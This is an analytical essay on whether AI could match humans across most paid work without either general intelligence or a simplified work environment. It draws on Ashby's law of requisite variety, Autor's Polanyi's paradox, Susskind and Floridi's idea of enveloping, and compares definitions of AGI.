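# Can AI match humans across paid work without general intelligence or a simplified environment?

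## The question and its terms

In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, the philosopher Floridi (2019) uses the dishwasher to show how machines often come to do human work. Engineers built a closed, waterproof box around a simple machine instead of building a humanoid robot to stand at the sink. Someone has to load the dishwasher, and the plates have to fit the rack, whereas a person can wash up in almost any kitchen, including one with a slow drain, a cast-iron pan and no sponge.

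Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know when machines could do most of the work that people do for pay, and they often tie the answer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as versatile as a person. One claim that might justify this link is that if machines match humans across most paid work, then either the machines are generally intelligent or someone has simplified the work environment to suit them. The claim has no standard statement. Different authors, mostly writing about other subjects, each made only part of it.

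The claim is that AI can match humans across most paid work only if it has general intelligence, works in a simplified environment, or both. To refute this, a critic would need an AI that does so without general intelligence, in settings that nobody has simplified.

A more familiar inference runs from G to M. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who held that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. One can accept this inference and still reject the claim, as Nilsson may have done. In the same passage he mentions automation through special-purpose systems and decides against it as a research programme, but he does not call it impossible.

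### What the terms cover

A machine matches humans at a task when its quality, reliability and total cost would lead a buyer to choose it over a person. Total cost includes setting the machine up, checking its output and paying for its mistakes. Spreadsheet arithmetic qualifies, since no firm would hire a clerk to do the same sums by hand. A program that drafts contracts for a few cents falls short if a lawyer must then check every clause at the usual hourly rate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a growing area of work in which automation costs almost nothing but checking the output remains infeasible. A cheap machine can fail to match people in such work because the buyer cannot tell its good output from its bad.

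This standard requires more than technical ability but less than actual adoption. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) points out that a task may become technically automatable before it is economically attractive to automate. Such a task does not yet count as a match. But a match is not disproved when a firm keeps its staff out of habit or because of a union agreement. The standard also compares AI with a particular human, whoever would otherwise get the buyer's work. Fletcher and Khan (2026) complain in *Pathways to AGI* that company definitions of AGI leave open whether the comparison is with the best person, a random person or an average.

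An economically relevant task is work that someone pays a person to do, so washing dishes in a restaurant counts but washing them at home does not. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) note in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI based on economic value treat other kinds of work as less valuable. This is a fair objection to using pay as a measure of intelligence, but it has less force against a claim about paid work.

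Jobs are bundles of such tasks. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) gives the example of radiologists, who read mammograms and, according to the US occupational database O*NET, have twenty-six other tasks, including comforting worried patients. Reading mammograms is not a whole job, because a hospital could buy it as a separate service and still need a radiologist.

A specialised system is built or trained for a listed set of tasks and needs new engineering to do others. Adams and colleagues give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not apply its skill elsewhere without substantial reprogramming. Their other example, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, would have needed reprogramming and human scoring of relevant data before it could help in insurance or a call centre. A legal assistant built on a large language model can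 look specialised, but only the product is narrow if the same model would take on medical or engineering questions without new engineering.

General intelligence here means the ability to take on unfamiliar tasks and cases without engineering for each one. In the "coffee test", for example, a robot enters an ordinary house it has never seen, finds the machine and the coffee, and works out which buttons to press. Generality comes in degrees, and the reference pages of LessWrong, a discussion site, place large language models well above chess programs and below people. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) count eight senses in which researchers use the word "generality". The sense that matters most for the claim is the ability to handle tasks that the makers did not foresee, rather than a long list of tasks that they did.

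The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in its 2013 post *What is AGI?* Suppose a team combined many of the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI". It would be superhuman at a few things, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI does not consider it generally intelligent, because it would not necessarily handle arbitrary problems in arbitrary settings or transfer learning from one domain to another. Adding more programs would let it do more things well but would not fix that defect.

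A narrowed environment is a work setting with some of its variation removed so that a less flexible machine can do the work. Variation means the range of different cases a worker may meet, including those that nobody listed beforehand. Floridi calls the process "enveloping", after the envelope of an industrial robot, the space in which it can work successfully. His examples include Amazon's warehouses, which are laid out for robotic shelves, and an airport, where a driverless shuttle is plausible because the operator controls the site, whereas the school bus in his village has to handle snow, country lanes and no satellite coverage. *AI and the path to envelopment* makes explicit that the setting may also be virtual. The setting also doesn't need to have been designed for AI. In *Can Robots Yearn For Phantom Limbs?*, Rao gives the example of a fixed-size spanner, which is useful only where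 the nuts are the right size, while a hand can turn many shapes, but with less force.

According to MIRI, Google first mapped the roads in high precision for its early driverless car, which the post calls a cheat. Mapping is task-specific preparation, meaning data, training, software and testing that fit a machine to one task or place. It doesn't simplify the environment, because the road still has the same cyclists and potholes. If the company then refuses trips outside the mapped area, it has also narrowed the work. Preparation and narrowing often occur together, but anyone testing the claim has to separate them, because the case against it depends on preparation being enough without narrowing.

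### Most tasks, all tasks, whole jobs

AI companies differ on how much work a machine must be able to do. Fletcher and Khan compare three wordings. Microsoft's head of AI refers to human performance at "all tasks", OpenAI to "most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind to "most cognitive tasks", which excludes manual work.

The claim is fairly safe if it refers to "all tasks", because these include dealing with the unforeseen, such as investigating a new kind of accident. A machine that does all of them without a simplified setting is hard to describe as anything but general. The claim is much easier to refute if it refers to "most tasks", since machines could skip the work of dealing with the unforeseen and still satisfy the condition. This second version is the one at issue, because "most paid work" means most tasks.

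Matching humans at whole jobs is harder than matching them at most tasks. If every job had 27 tasks and machines matched humans at 26 of them, machines would match humans at 96 percent of tasks but at no complete job. The weight given to each job also matters. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it performs a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann sets his threshold at half of all jobs weighted by money, so a surgeon's job would count for more than a cleaner's.

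The date of the list also matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that sorts definitions of AGI into families, mentions a common forecasting threshold, the ability to automate more than ninety percent of the economic roles of 2025. Naming a year keeps the threshold from shifting as jobs change. Brynjolfsson cites a finding that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, so a machine that could do every task on a list from 1940 would cover a good deal less than most paid work today.

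### Two readings of a narrowed environment

On the first reading, the machine works in its own simplified setting, but the buyer gets the same product as before. When a restaurant installs a dishwasher, its customers still eat off clean plates and don't care how they were washed. One can still compare the machine, plate for plate, with a person washing by hand.

In the second reading, the market's buyers, suppliers and rules change until people too must compete on simplified terms. Suppose insurers stop accepting letters and telephone calls and take claims only through a fixed online form. A clerk who was good at calming angry callers and piecing together muddled stories can now offer only what the form allows. The machine matches the clerk partly because the work no longer includes the part the clerk did better. An older editorial, *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (Floridi, 2011), contains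 a root of this idea. It warns that technologies may shape our surroundings and constrain people to adjust to them, because that is sometimes the only way to make things work. Floridi was writing about technology in general and did not go as far as applying the idea to labour markets.

The first reading can be tested by inspecting the machine's workplace, but the second requires comparing what buyers paid for before and after. Almost any change in an industry could be mistaken for narrowing, so a defender of the claim could explain away every counterexample by finding some way the market had become simpler. The second reading is defensible only if the person using it can say which variation disappeared and show that the machine would have failed if that variation had remained.

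### Why the definition of general intelligence cannot be economic

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If that definition replaces "generally intelligent", the claim becomes that if machines match humans across most paid work, then either they outperform humans at most paid work or someone has narrowed the environment. The conclusion then repeats the condition, except that it requires machines to be autonomous and to outperform humans rather than match them. The part about the environment adds almost nothing, and no fact about how versatile the machines are could count against the claim.

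The plural "systems" in the charter's definition makes this problem worse. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the economic family of definitions as covering a single system or a collection of them. Ten thousand specialised programs, one per occupation, could then count as AGI if together they did most paid work. A critic would offer this case as a counterexample to the claim that matching humans across paid work requires general intelligence, but under the charter's definition it supports the claim.

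MIRI's post has the same difficulty. It explains general intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, then leans towards Nilsson's "employment test" as a working definition, which requires AI programs to have at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely. To make the test concrete, it suggests a list of such jobs with a vocational exam for each. A Kludge AI with one component per exam might pass them all and still be unable to transfer learning, which is why MIRI denied it general intelligence a few paragraphs earlier. Human intelligence testing has a similar history. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart recall the psychologist Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is what the tests test.

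As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* acknowledges, economic definitions have the merit of tying an abstract debate to a measurable social consequence. But the paper objects that economic value is not a cognitive property, so these definitions mix what a system can do with the economics of deploying it. Mixing them may do no harm when tracking what happens to workers, but the claim here is about how the two relate, so it needs a measure of generality that can be applied without looking at the labour market. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) shows that this is possible. It specifies tasks that test particular cognitive abilities, and it disclaims any direct prediction of automation. *Our principles* (2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

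The claim that an environment is narrow is also empty if the only evidence for it is that a machine copes there.

### Four combinations and what to expect in each

Floridi describes a trade-off in which more sophisticated machines need less enveloping. Both conditions therefore vary by degree, and a real workplace will often fall between the corners. The corners are still useful because they lead to different forecasts.

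| AI | Environment | What a forecaster would expect |
|---|---|---|
| General | Not narrowed | Machines enter existing workplaces as they stand. Wide automation comes after general AI, at a pace set by cost and adoption. |
| General | Narrowed | Automation is cheapest and probably quickest. It is hard to tell how much of it the machines' generality explains. |
| Not general | Narrowed | Automation spreads industry by industry as firms rebuild their sites and procedures. It may become wide before general AI exists. |
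| Not general | Not narrowed | If the claim is true, machines take over scattered tasks and people keep most paid work. Wide automation in this row would refute it. |

The last row matters most for forecasting. If the claim is false, specialised systems could take over most paid work in unsimplified settings before general AI arrives. Someone who watched only for general AI would be watching for the wrong event, and a government that timed its labour policy to general AI's arrival would act too late.

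Even if the claim is true, the third row also allows wide automation without general AI, provided that firms can afford to narrow enough of the economy. Arguing from "no general AI yet" to "most paid work is safe for now" therefore requires both the claim and some reason to think that narrowing will not go that far.

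## The argument that one of the two conditions is needed

Anyone defending the claim has to explain why engineers could not prepare specialised systems for the economy as it is. No single author gives the whole explanation, but the parts that different authors give can be combined into an argument with four premises.

1. Paid work contains variation that nobody can fully list beforehand.
2. A machine that matches people at such work must handle this variation, or someone must remove it.
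3. To handle it, the machine needs either general intelligence or preparation for each case.
4. Preparation for each case cannot cover most of the economy at an acceptable cost.

Therefore machines can match people across most paid work only if they are generally intelligent or someone has narrowed the environment.

A locksmith who answers emergency calls meets warped doors, locks he has never seen and customers who may not live at the address. A machine could do his job if it could work out an unfamiliar lock on the spot, as he does, if engineers prepared it for every lock and every kind of damaged door, or if the city required the same lock on every door. According to the argument, preparation may succeed for locks but costs too much for the economy as a whole, so AI needs either general intelligence or a simplified environment to match humans across paid work.

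The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the argument works task by task. Suppose engineers can afford to prepare machines for 45 percent of paid work. If firms then narrow the variation in another 6 percent, machines match people across most paid work without general intelligence, and 94 percent of the work keeps all its variation. The conclusion is still true, since some narrowing was necessary, but a forecaster would learn very little from it. Premise 4 is useful only if it means that engineers can afford to prepare machines for well under half of paid work.

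### Where the parts come from

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of the future, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described the choice between handling variation and removing it: "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism" (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). Langlois gives the example of the American West, which explorers crossed on foot and railway companies crossed by laying track.

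Simon thought that people kept their greatest advantage in using the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver, in using their senses and hands flexibly, and in having legs that could carry this equipment over rough terrain to wherever someone needed it. His view supports only part of the argument, because he also predicted that within much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation.

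The two statements are compatible because Simon was writing about comparative advantage, which depends on what each party does relatively well. In his example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. He therefore expected the share of bookkeepers among employees to fall and the share of stenographers to rise. By the same reasoning, people might keep the varied work even after machines had become better at it. Langlois goes further, arguing that it will still make economic sense to build narrow machines whatever the limits of AI turn out to be. So Simon is a source for the either/or in premise 2, but he gives no reason to think that machines need general intelligence to cope with variation.

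*Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) explains why variation is a problem for programmers. It starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. People can break an egg over the edge of a bowl, or recognise a bird from a glimpse, without being able to state the rules they follow. A conventional program consists of stated rules, so a programmer cannot write one for a task whose rules they cannot state. Autor calls this constraint Polanyi's paradox.

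Autor describes two ways engineers get round it. One is environmental control, his term for simplifying the setting until the machine no longer needs the missing skill, as on a car assembly line. The other is machine learning, in which a program infers from examples how to do what nobody can spell out. Environmental control is the same as narrowing, but machine learning does not correspond to general intelligence. The systems Autor had in mind learned one task from a large set of labelled examples, which is a form of task-specific preparation.

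The idea that the machine should be general comes more directly from Nilsson. In 2005 he proposed his employment test as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his proposal, in which he referred to the job classifications of America's Job Bank. The test measures progress by the fraction of people's jobs that machines can do acceptably. Adams and colleagues report that Nilsson wanted researchers to begin with a system that had few but extensive built-in abilities and could learn, or be taught, any of thousands of jobs. He left open whether special-purpose systems could pass the same test at a higher price.

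### Ashby's law and the second premise

In 1956, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a theorem that formalizes premise 2. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he presents it as a game played on a table. One player picks a row. The other sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. The second player wants the same good outcome every time. In a workplace, the rows are the kinds of case that come in, the columns are the machine's possible responses, and the cells are the results the customer gets.

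Ashby's law of requisite variety gives a lower limit on how much the outcomes must vary:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

The disturbances are the cases, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. When all possibilities are equally likely, the entropy in bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them, so 8 possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits and 64 have an entropy of 6.

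The law holds provided that different disturbances give different outcomes under any one response, so no outcome appears twice in the same column.

Imagine a workshop that receives 64 equally likely kinds of fault (6 bits) and has a repair machine with 8 possible repairs (at most 3 bits). At least 6 − 3 = 3 bits of uncontrolled outcome remain. Counting confirms this. By the condition, each repair gives the outcome "works again" for at most one kind of fault, so the machine can fix at most 8 of the 64. The same limit applies to every other outcome, so at least 8 different outcomes must occur. Premise 2 gives the workshop two options. It could remove variation by accepting only 8 kinds of fault. The minimum would then fall to 3 − 3 = 0 bits, and the machine could return every item in working order, provided that its repairs suit the remaining faults. Or the workshop could handle the variation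 by buying a machine with 64 repairs.

In the general proof, D is the disturbance, R is the response, E is the outcome, and H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known.

- The joint uncertainty of D and R can be split in two ways, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
- The condition means that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).
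- Hence H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R), which equals the joint uncertainty of R and E and cannot exceed H(R) + H(E).
- Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

Since H(R|D) is never negative, the simple form of the law follows. The longer form also shows that having many responses does not help a machine that cannot tell the cases apart. If the machine picks its repairs without regard to the fault, H(R|D) equals H(R), and the minimum returns to the full 6 bits. Ashby therefore treats the regulator, his term for whatever chooses the responses, as a communication channel, and shows that it cannot regulate more than it can transmit.

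Ashby points out that no new invention could overturn this result, because it is a fact about arranging items in a table. For the same reason, it contains no information about paid work, such as how many kinds of case a locksmith or a claims clerk meets, or whether the condition holds in their trades.

Often a single repair, such as a new battery, can cure several faults. Ashby extends the law to such situations, and Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on a reference site about cybernetics, gives the extended form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V is variety on the same logarithmic scale and K is the part that the situation absorbs by itself. If each of the 8 repairs cures 8 kinds of fault, K is 3 bits and the minimum is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0, so the machine can cope with all 64 faults. A long list of different cases therefore proves little until someone shows how many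 of them need different treatment.

Ashby's law doesn't require the responses to come from any particular source either. In one of Ashby's exercises, the outcome is the response minus twice the disturbance, all in whole numbers, and the player wants the outcome to be 37. The player can achieve this by responding with 37 plus twice the disturbance. This formula gives a different response to each of infinitely many disturbances, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Ashby's law therefore supports premise 2 but not premise 3.

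### Premise 1: can anyone list the cases?

Ashby's exercise also shows that premise 1 is too broad. Nobody can list every pair of numbers a bookkeeper might have to multiply, yet a pocket calculator can multiply any of them by following a known rule. The premise should cover only variation that people can neither list nor capture in a rule beforehand.

Polanyi's paradox explains why people often cannot state the rule, but the premise also requires a varied world. Someone on an assembly line may fit the same part by feel all day, using a skill she could not describe on cases that hardly vary.

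For the other half, Adams and colleagues describe an open setting. They require tests of general AI to take place in an environment where the system cannot rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events, but they did not survey workplaces to see how many fit that description. Emergency plumbing clearly does, while a payroll office comes much closer to having a fixed library.

The size of modern training sets poses a more serious challenge. In 2014, Autor reported that some computer scientists expected machine learning to match or exceed human ability as computing power and training data grew, while others suspected that it would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. He illustrated the doubt with chair recognition. A list of features fails because some chairs have no legs and others have no back. A program that learns from thousands of pictures does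 better, but it may need to reason about what people can comfortably sit on to rule out a traffic cone, which also looks somewhat like a chair.

Autor's examples of machine learning are now dated. One is Watson, the quiz-playing system that answered "Toronto" to a question about cities in the United States. Large language models came later and learn from far larger and more varied collections of text, which strengthens the optimists' side of the disagreement. A complaint that no one in a small firm has ever seen, and that is therefore unlisted for the firm, may still resemble thousands of complaints in the training data.

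This weakens premise 1 without refuting it. Some facts are missing from any training set because they are local or recent, such as the wiring behind a particular wall, a salesman's promise to a client last week, or a fraud invented this morning. How much this matters depends on how much of what buyers pay for involves such facts. Premise 1 requires only that some variation can't be listed, so a tiny amount would make it true but of no use to the argument.

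### Premise 2: how much failure will a buyer accept?

Premise 2 is too strong as stated, because a machine can match people without being perfect. Suppose a person answers customers' queries for £10 each and makes no mistakes, while a machine costs £1 per query and gets one in twenty wrong. If each mistake costs £50 to put right, the machine's average cost is £3.50 per query and the buyer will choose it. If each mistake costs £400, the average is £21 and the buyer will keep the person. The machine handles the same share of the variation whatever a mistake costs, but it is the less expensive option only when that cost is below £180.

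The workshop example didn't show this because it made all the faults equally likely. Suppose instead that 8 of the 64 faults make up 99 percent of the work, in equal shares, and the other 56 share the remaining 1 percent. The uncertainty in the cases is then about 3.1 bits instead of 6, and the minimum for the 8-repair machine falls from 3 bits to about 0.1. The machine could fix 99 of every 100 items even though it can't repair most kinds of fault. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the hundredth item. Entropy doesn't measure this, so the law treats a slightly late delivery and a wrecked engine simply as two different outcomes.

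A third way to deal with variation, besides handling it or removing it from the work, is to pass it to a person. Langlois, drawing on the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, describes workers who act as buffers between an unpredictable world and a system that needs predictable inputs. A professor, for example, turns an essay into a letter grade, which the registrar's office can then process by routine. In Langlois's view, firms can never fully remove variation and can at best push it up the hierarchy to more adaptable people.

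The registrar's computer matches a clerk who files grades but not the professor, so it doesn't give a critic a counterexample. But the split between their work matters for how one counts automated work. If the professor's part is small and the clerk's is large, a firm can automate most of the paid hours while people handle all the difficult cases.

Premise 2 would be better stated as the claim that the machine must handle enough of the variation that its failures, together with the people who catch them, cost less than the work it saves. This version is hard to deny. The flexibility required would also differ from trade to trade, so a machine may be good enough to answer queries about parcels but far from good enough to set drug doses.

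### Premise 3: Susskind's objection

In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, the economist Susskind (2017) argues against inferring that machines cannot do a task because its rules are unstated. He targets a hypothesis that Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane put forward in 2003. They called a task routine if a worker can do it by following explicit rules, and they assumed that computers replace people in routine tasks and assist them in the others.

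Susskind lists forecasts that went wrong. The 2003 paper gave driving through city traffic as an example of a non-routine task, and a type of driverless car appeared two years later, though with a low level of autonomy. In 2013 Autor and a co-author described taking orders and waiting at table as beyond the reach of machines. Later that year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In 2015 Autor gave recognising a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another such task, and an app for identifying birds came out within months.

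Susskind thinks these surprises are only partly explained by the idea that the tasks were routine after all, with machine learning uncovering the hidden rules that people follow. Machines often follow rules that have nothing to do with ours. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by evaluating 200 million moves a second, which no person does. A system for detecting skin cancer was as accurate as dermatologists at predicting whether a discolouration was cancerous, and it drew on 129,450 past cases, more than a doctor could review in a lifetime. Whether people can explain their own skill therefore doesn't settle whether a machine can do the task. Susskind proposes asking instead whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that someone can compose a routine by which a machine performs it, however people do it.

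He is right about the inference from tacit knowledge, and a defender of the claim should stop relying on it. But his examples weaken premise 3 much less, because the premise already allows for machines that cope through preparation. The 129,450 past cases are preparation, as were the road maps for Google's early driverless car, which Autor compares to a train on invisible tracks. Chess has a fixed board and fixed rules, so Deep Blue never faced a kind of situation that hadn't been listed in advance. The restaurant tablet narrows the task, because the diner chooses from what the screen offers and nobody has to interpret a vague request. None of these machines handled open-ended variation without general intelligence, preparation or a simpler setting.

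The objection does change how much the argument depends on premise 4. If preparation can succeed by any method, it can extend to more tasks than Polanyi's paradox suggests, and economists who tried to say where it would stop have a poor record. Susskind's own criterion doesn't help much in finding that limit. Under it, a task is routinisable if someone can find a routine for it, so the hypothesis that machines take over routinisable tasks comes close to saying that they take over the tasks they can do. He adds that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time. In practice, we may not learn that a task is routinisable until a machine can do it.

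### Premise 3: the middle ground

Another difficulty is that premise 3 is false if "preparation for each case" means preparation for each instance of a task. A good chair recogniser can identify a chair that was in none of its training pictures, even though it is not generally intelligent and nobody prepared it for that particular chair. A system can learn a type of task once and then cope with new instances of it.

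The premise becomes plausible again if we count preparation by kinds of task or workplace instead of by instances. Then a machine handles unlisted variation either because its ability carries over between kinds of work or because engineers prepared it for each kind separately. In a footnote, Autor asks whether engineers could easily adapt a program that recognised chairs by reasoning about human anatomy so that it recognised bicycles, or whether that would take another set of abilities, since a bicycle has to support someone who is balancing and moving. The more often engineers have to start again for a new kind of task, the more specialised the system is.

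Even so, general systems need preparation too. Nilsson's ideal machine would have to learn each of its thousands of jobs, as a lawyer would have to train for years to become a surgeon. Adams and colleagues distinguish education, which a general system could receive as a person does, from reprogramming, which they compare to performing brain surgery on someone whenever he faces a new sort of task. A machine that picks up a new job from the manual and a week of corrections, as a new employee might, is general in the sense that matters here, while one that a team of engineers must spend a year adapting to the job is specialised. Many systems will fall between these extremes, needing, for example, a few days of work by one technician for each new client.

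Generality is a matter of degree, so anyone defending the claim has to say beforehand how much preparation a general system may need. Otherwise they can call any system general once it succeeds, and no evidence can count against the claim. Without such a limit, a critic can also call a versatile system specialised because someone wrote it a page of instructions.

### Premise 4: the cost of preparation

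Once we count by kinds of work in premise 3, we should do the same in premise 4. Premise 4 then becomes the claim that preparing machines separately for each kind of work cannot cover most of the economy cheaply enough for buyers to choose the machines.

This claim is about difficulty, and it allows that a specialised system could be built for any given task. Consider open-heart surgery in an ordinary operating theatre that nobody has standardised. A forecaster may grant that engineers could in principle build a narrow system that does it well and knows nothing of physics or law, and still be confident that they will first find a way to build a general reasoner that can perform the surgery. He might point to the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection never favoured anyone for doing astrophysics, yet it produced brains that can do astrophysics and the other sciences. This suggests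 that general ability may be easier to find than a separate solution to each hard problem.

This forecaster predicts the order in which inventions will arrive, which is weaker than claiming that general intelligence is necessary. His evidence is also indirect. Engineers, unlike natural selection, can choose one task, then collect data and spend money until the machine works, so narrow solutions may come sooner for them. If he is right, wide automation in unsimplified settings will arrive with general AI. But the absence of general AI would not prove that surgeons' work is safe from automation, because he concedes that a narrow system could do it.

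Whether premise 4 is true depends on how many kinds of work need separate preparation, how much it costs to prepare and maintain a system for each one, and how many buyers share that cost. A hard example such as surgery is therefore not enough to establish it. If preparation costs £1 million, that is £1 per case over a million cases but £10,000 per case over a hundred.

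## Changing the physical environment to suit machines

If preparing a machine for every case costs too much, a firm can reduce the variety of cases. Railways, factories and warehouses have all done this in much the same way. Engineers find out which differences between cases the machine can't handle, remove those differences or keep them out, and make what remains as uniform as they can. People handle the exceptions that remain.

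### How a simpler setting replaces intelligence

Engineers have to know both the machine and the place to find which differences in the environment affect the machine. Mud, ruts and loose stones impede a wheeled vehicle, but the plants beside the track don't affect it. Road builders can therefore drain, level and pave a strip a few metres wide and ignore nearly everything else that varies in the landscape.

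Other variation is expensive to remove but easy to keep out of a machine's workspace. In warehouses like Amazon's, wheeled robots carry shelving units unaided across a floor that people normally keep off, so the robots don't have to predict how people will move. They bring the shelves to stations at the edge of the floor, where people pick out objects as different as a bottle of shampoo and a loosely wrapped scarf. Engineers have also built robot arms for picking, but keeping people off the floor doesn't make picking easier, because an arm still has to handle objects as floppy as the scarf.

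Engineers developed the assembly line by standardising both the parts and the work. According to Langlois, tools became precise enough to make truly standard parts only in the early twentieth century, and by 1913 Henry Ford and his engineers had begun to introduce the moving line. They divided the work into short routine operations, so that a worker with a square hole to fill always got a square peg. Langlois adds that speed makes such a system fragile, because a craftsman who gets a round peg can file it down, but one wrong part on a fast line may stop everyone's work.

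Factories like Ford's made the jobs on the line simpler, but each factory as a whole still depended on human intelligence. Engineers used much of it in advance, when they designed the line. Toolmakers, maintenance crews, inspectors and schedulers, who needed a wider range of skills than the line workers, supplied the rest by catching wrong parts and responding when something broke.

These changes can increase output per worker enormously. In Adam Smith's day, ten men who divided the work between them made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Langlois cites figures from Marx's time that come to almost 600,000 a day for one woman or girl minding four machines. By 1980, one person minding 24 machines could make about 6 million a day.

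Machines like these often don't repeat the steps people used to take. Match making in the Swedish town of Jönköping began as cottage work, with different people cutting the sticks, folding and gluing the boxes, and coating the tips with chemicals. From 1870 the inventor Alexander Lagerman built machines that combined many of these tasks, often in a very different sequence. Langlois thinks this is typical, because engineers who want a machine to take over several tasks usually have to redesign the work around the machine's way of processing information. This makes it hard to compare machines with people task by task, since some of the tasks no longer exist, but the finished products can still be compared.

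Floridi argues in *Enveloping the World* that enveloping has spread far beyond dishwashers and factories. It is now an everyday process that builds up as people add sensors, radio tags, satellites and machine-readable documents. Much of the work of simplifying a new machine's setting may therefore have already been done for other reasons. For example, satellite positioning existed before robotaxis.

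### Long lists and incomplete lists

The cases a machine handles don't all have to be alike. Langlois calls variation *parametric* if every case comes from a known and complete set of possibilities, and *structural* if it does not. Telling square pegs from round and triangular ones involves parametric variation, while a whale on the assembly line, to use his example, would be structural. A computer maker that offers 5 processors, 4 sizes of memory, 6 drives and 3 screens sells 360 different machines, and an automated plant could build all of them because every option is known in advance. Langlois describes the computer company Dell as working this way, with customers choosing from a wide but fixed list of options.

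Engineers can therefore leave a lot of variety in a setting if they can list every case the machine will face. As computers make longer lists easier to handle, engineers need to narrow the setting less. Cases that are not on any list remain difficult.

The psychologist Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, makes a similar distinction. In what he calls a small world, someone knows everything that may happen and the consequences of each possibility. In a large world, nobody knows all of this, or it changes in unexpected ways. His "stable-world principle" is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, such as chess, and struggle with problems such as predicting whether an offender will commit another crime.

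Gigerenzer illustrates the principle with Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of doctor visits related to flu from people's Google searches. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the system on data from 2003 to 2007. It learned that flu is high in winter and low in summer. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, the system's estimates were too low for months. The engineers increased the variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated the share in 100 of 108 weeks. A much simpler rule predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. Between 2007 and 2015, that rule had an average error of 9 percent, compared with 20 percent for Google's system.

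This comparison shows the danger of relying on old data when the world changes. It also shows that a one-line rule with no general intelligence can cope with an unstable environment that nobody has simplified. The rule works because the number of flu cases usually changes little from one week to the next. When researchers tested forecasts three to four weeks ahead, its advantage faded and a neural network did best. So we can't tell from instability alone how intelligent a machine has to be.

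Gigerenzer also thinks that people will have to adapt to AI. In Kanebridge News' *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, he says the world has to become more predictable for people to get the full benefit of AI. In an interview with The Spectator Australia, he worries that people will adapt too much and let the companies behind AI change their lives.

Driving is his most specific example. In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he predicts that cars will reach Level 4, where they drive themselves within restricted areas, but not Level 5, where they drive safely in all conditions without human backup. He thinks Level 4 cars need a stable environment and more predictable people, and that we may eventually lose the right to drive.

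A ban on human drivers would simplify the roads, and robotaxis could then take the whole market without ever having matched human drivers on the roads as they are now. But the robotaxi services now running in American cities already share the streets with ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, which counts against the idea that Level 4 automation must wait until people become more predictable.

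### What does not count as narrowing

Some work is already uniform before a firm buys a machine to do it. A payroll office, for example, had the same sums to do before and after it bought a computer. The computer matched people at this work without anyone simplifying it, although the match is not very impressive because the task was easy.

Refusing difficult cases is harder to classify. A driverless taxi company that turns down trips to a mountain village has narrowed the setting in which its cars work, but people in the village still need taxis, and human drivers still earn money from those trips. If someone had paved the mountain road, the cars might have been able to make them. An estimate of how much paid work machines can do should therefore count the cases that a firm has made easier and leave out those it has declined.

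Giving a worker a better tool is different again. Langlois uses "tool" for a device that amplifies the skill of someone who still does the task, and "machine" for a device that takes the task over. Carpenters still assemble houses with tools, even if the tools are now electric, whereas machines make plywood. The mechanical digger did the work of many men with shovels, but its operator needed more skill than they had. The operator noticing a buried pipe in time is not evidence that the digger could work without him.

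### Where the ability lies

A machine that works well only in a simplified setting raises the question of whether the ability belongs to the machine. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue that intelligence never belongs to an agent alone. They define it as the disposition to perform tasks successfully and attribute it to an "agent-in-context", which is the agent together with the environment, technology, language and other agents that its performance depends on. For example, a battery, a wire and a lamp socket together have the disposition to light any bulb screwed into the socket, but no single part or pair of parts has it. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is bound to particular contexts and tasks, and that no single scale can compare the intelligence of different agents.

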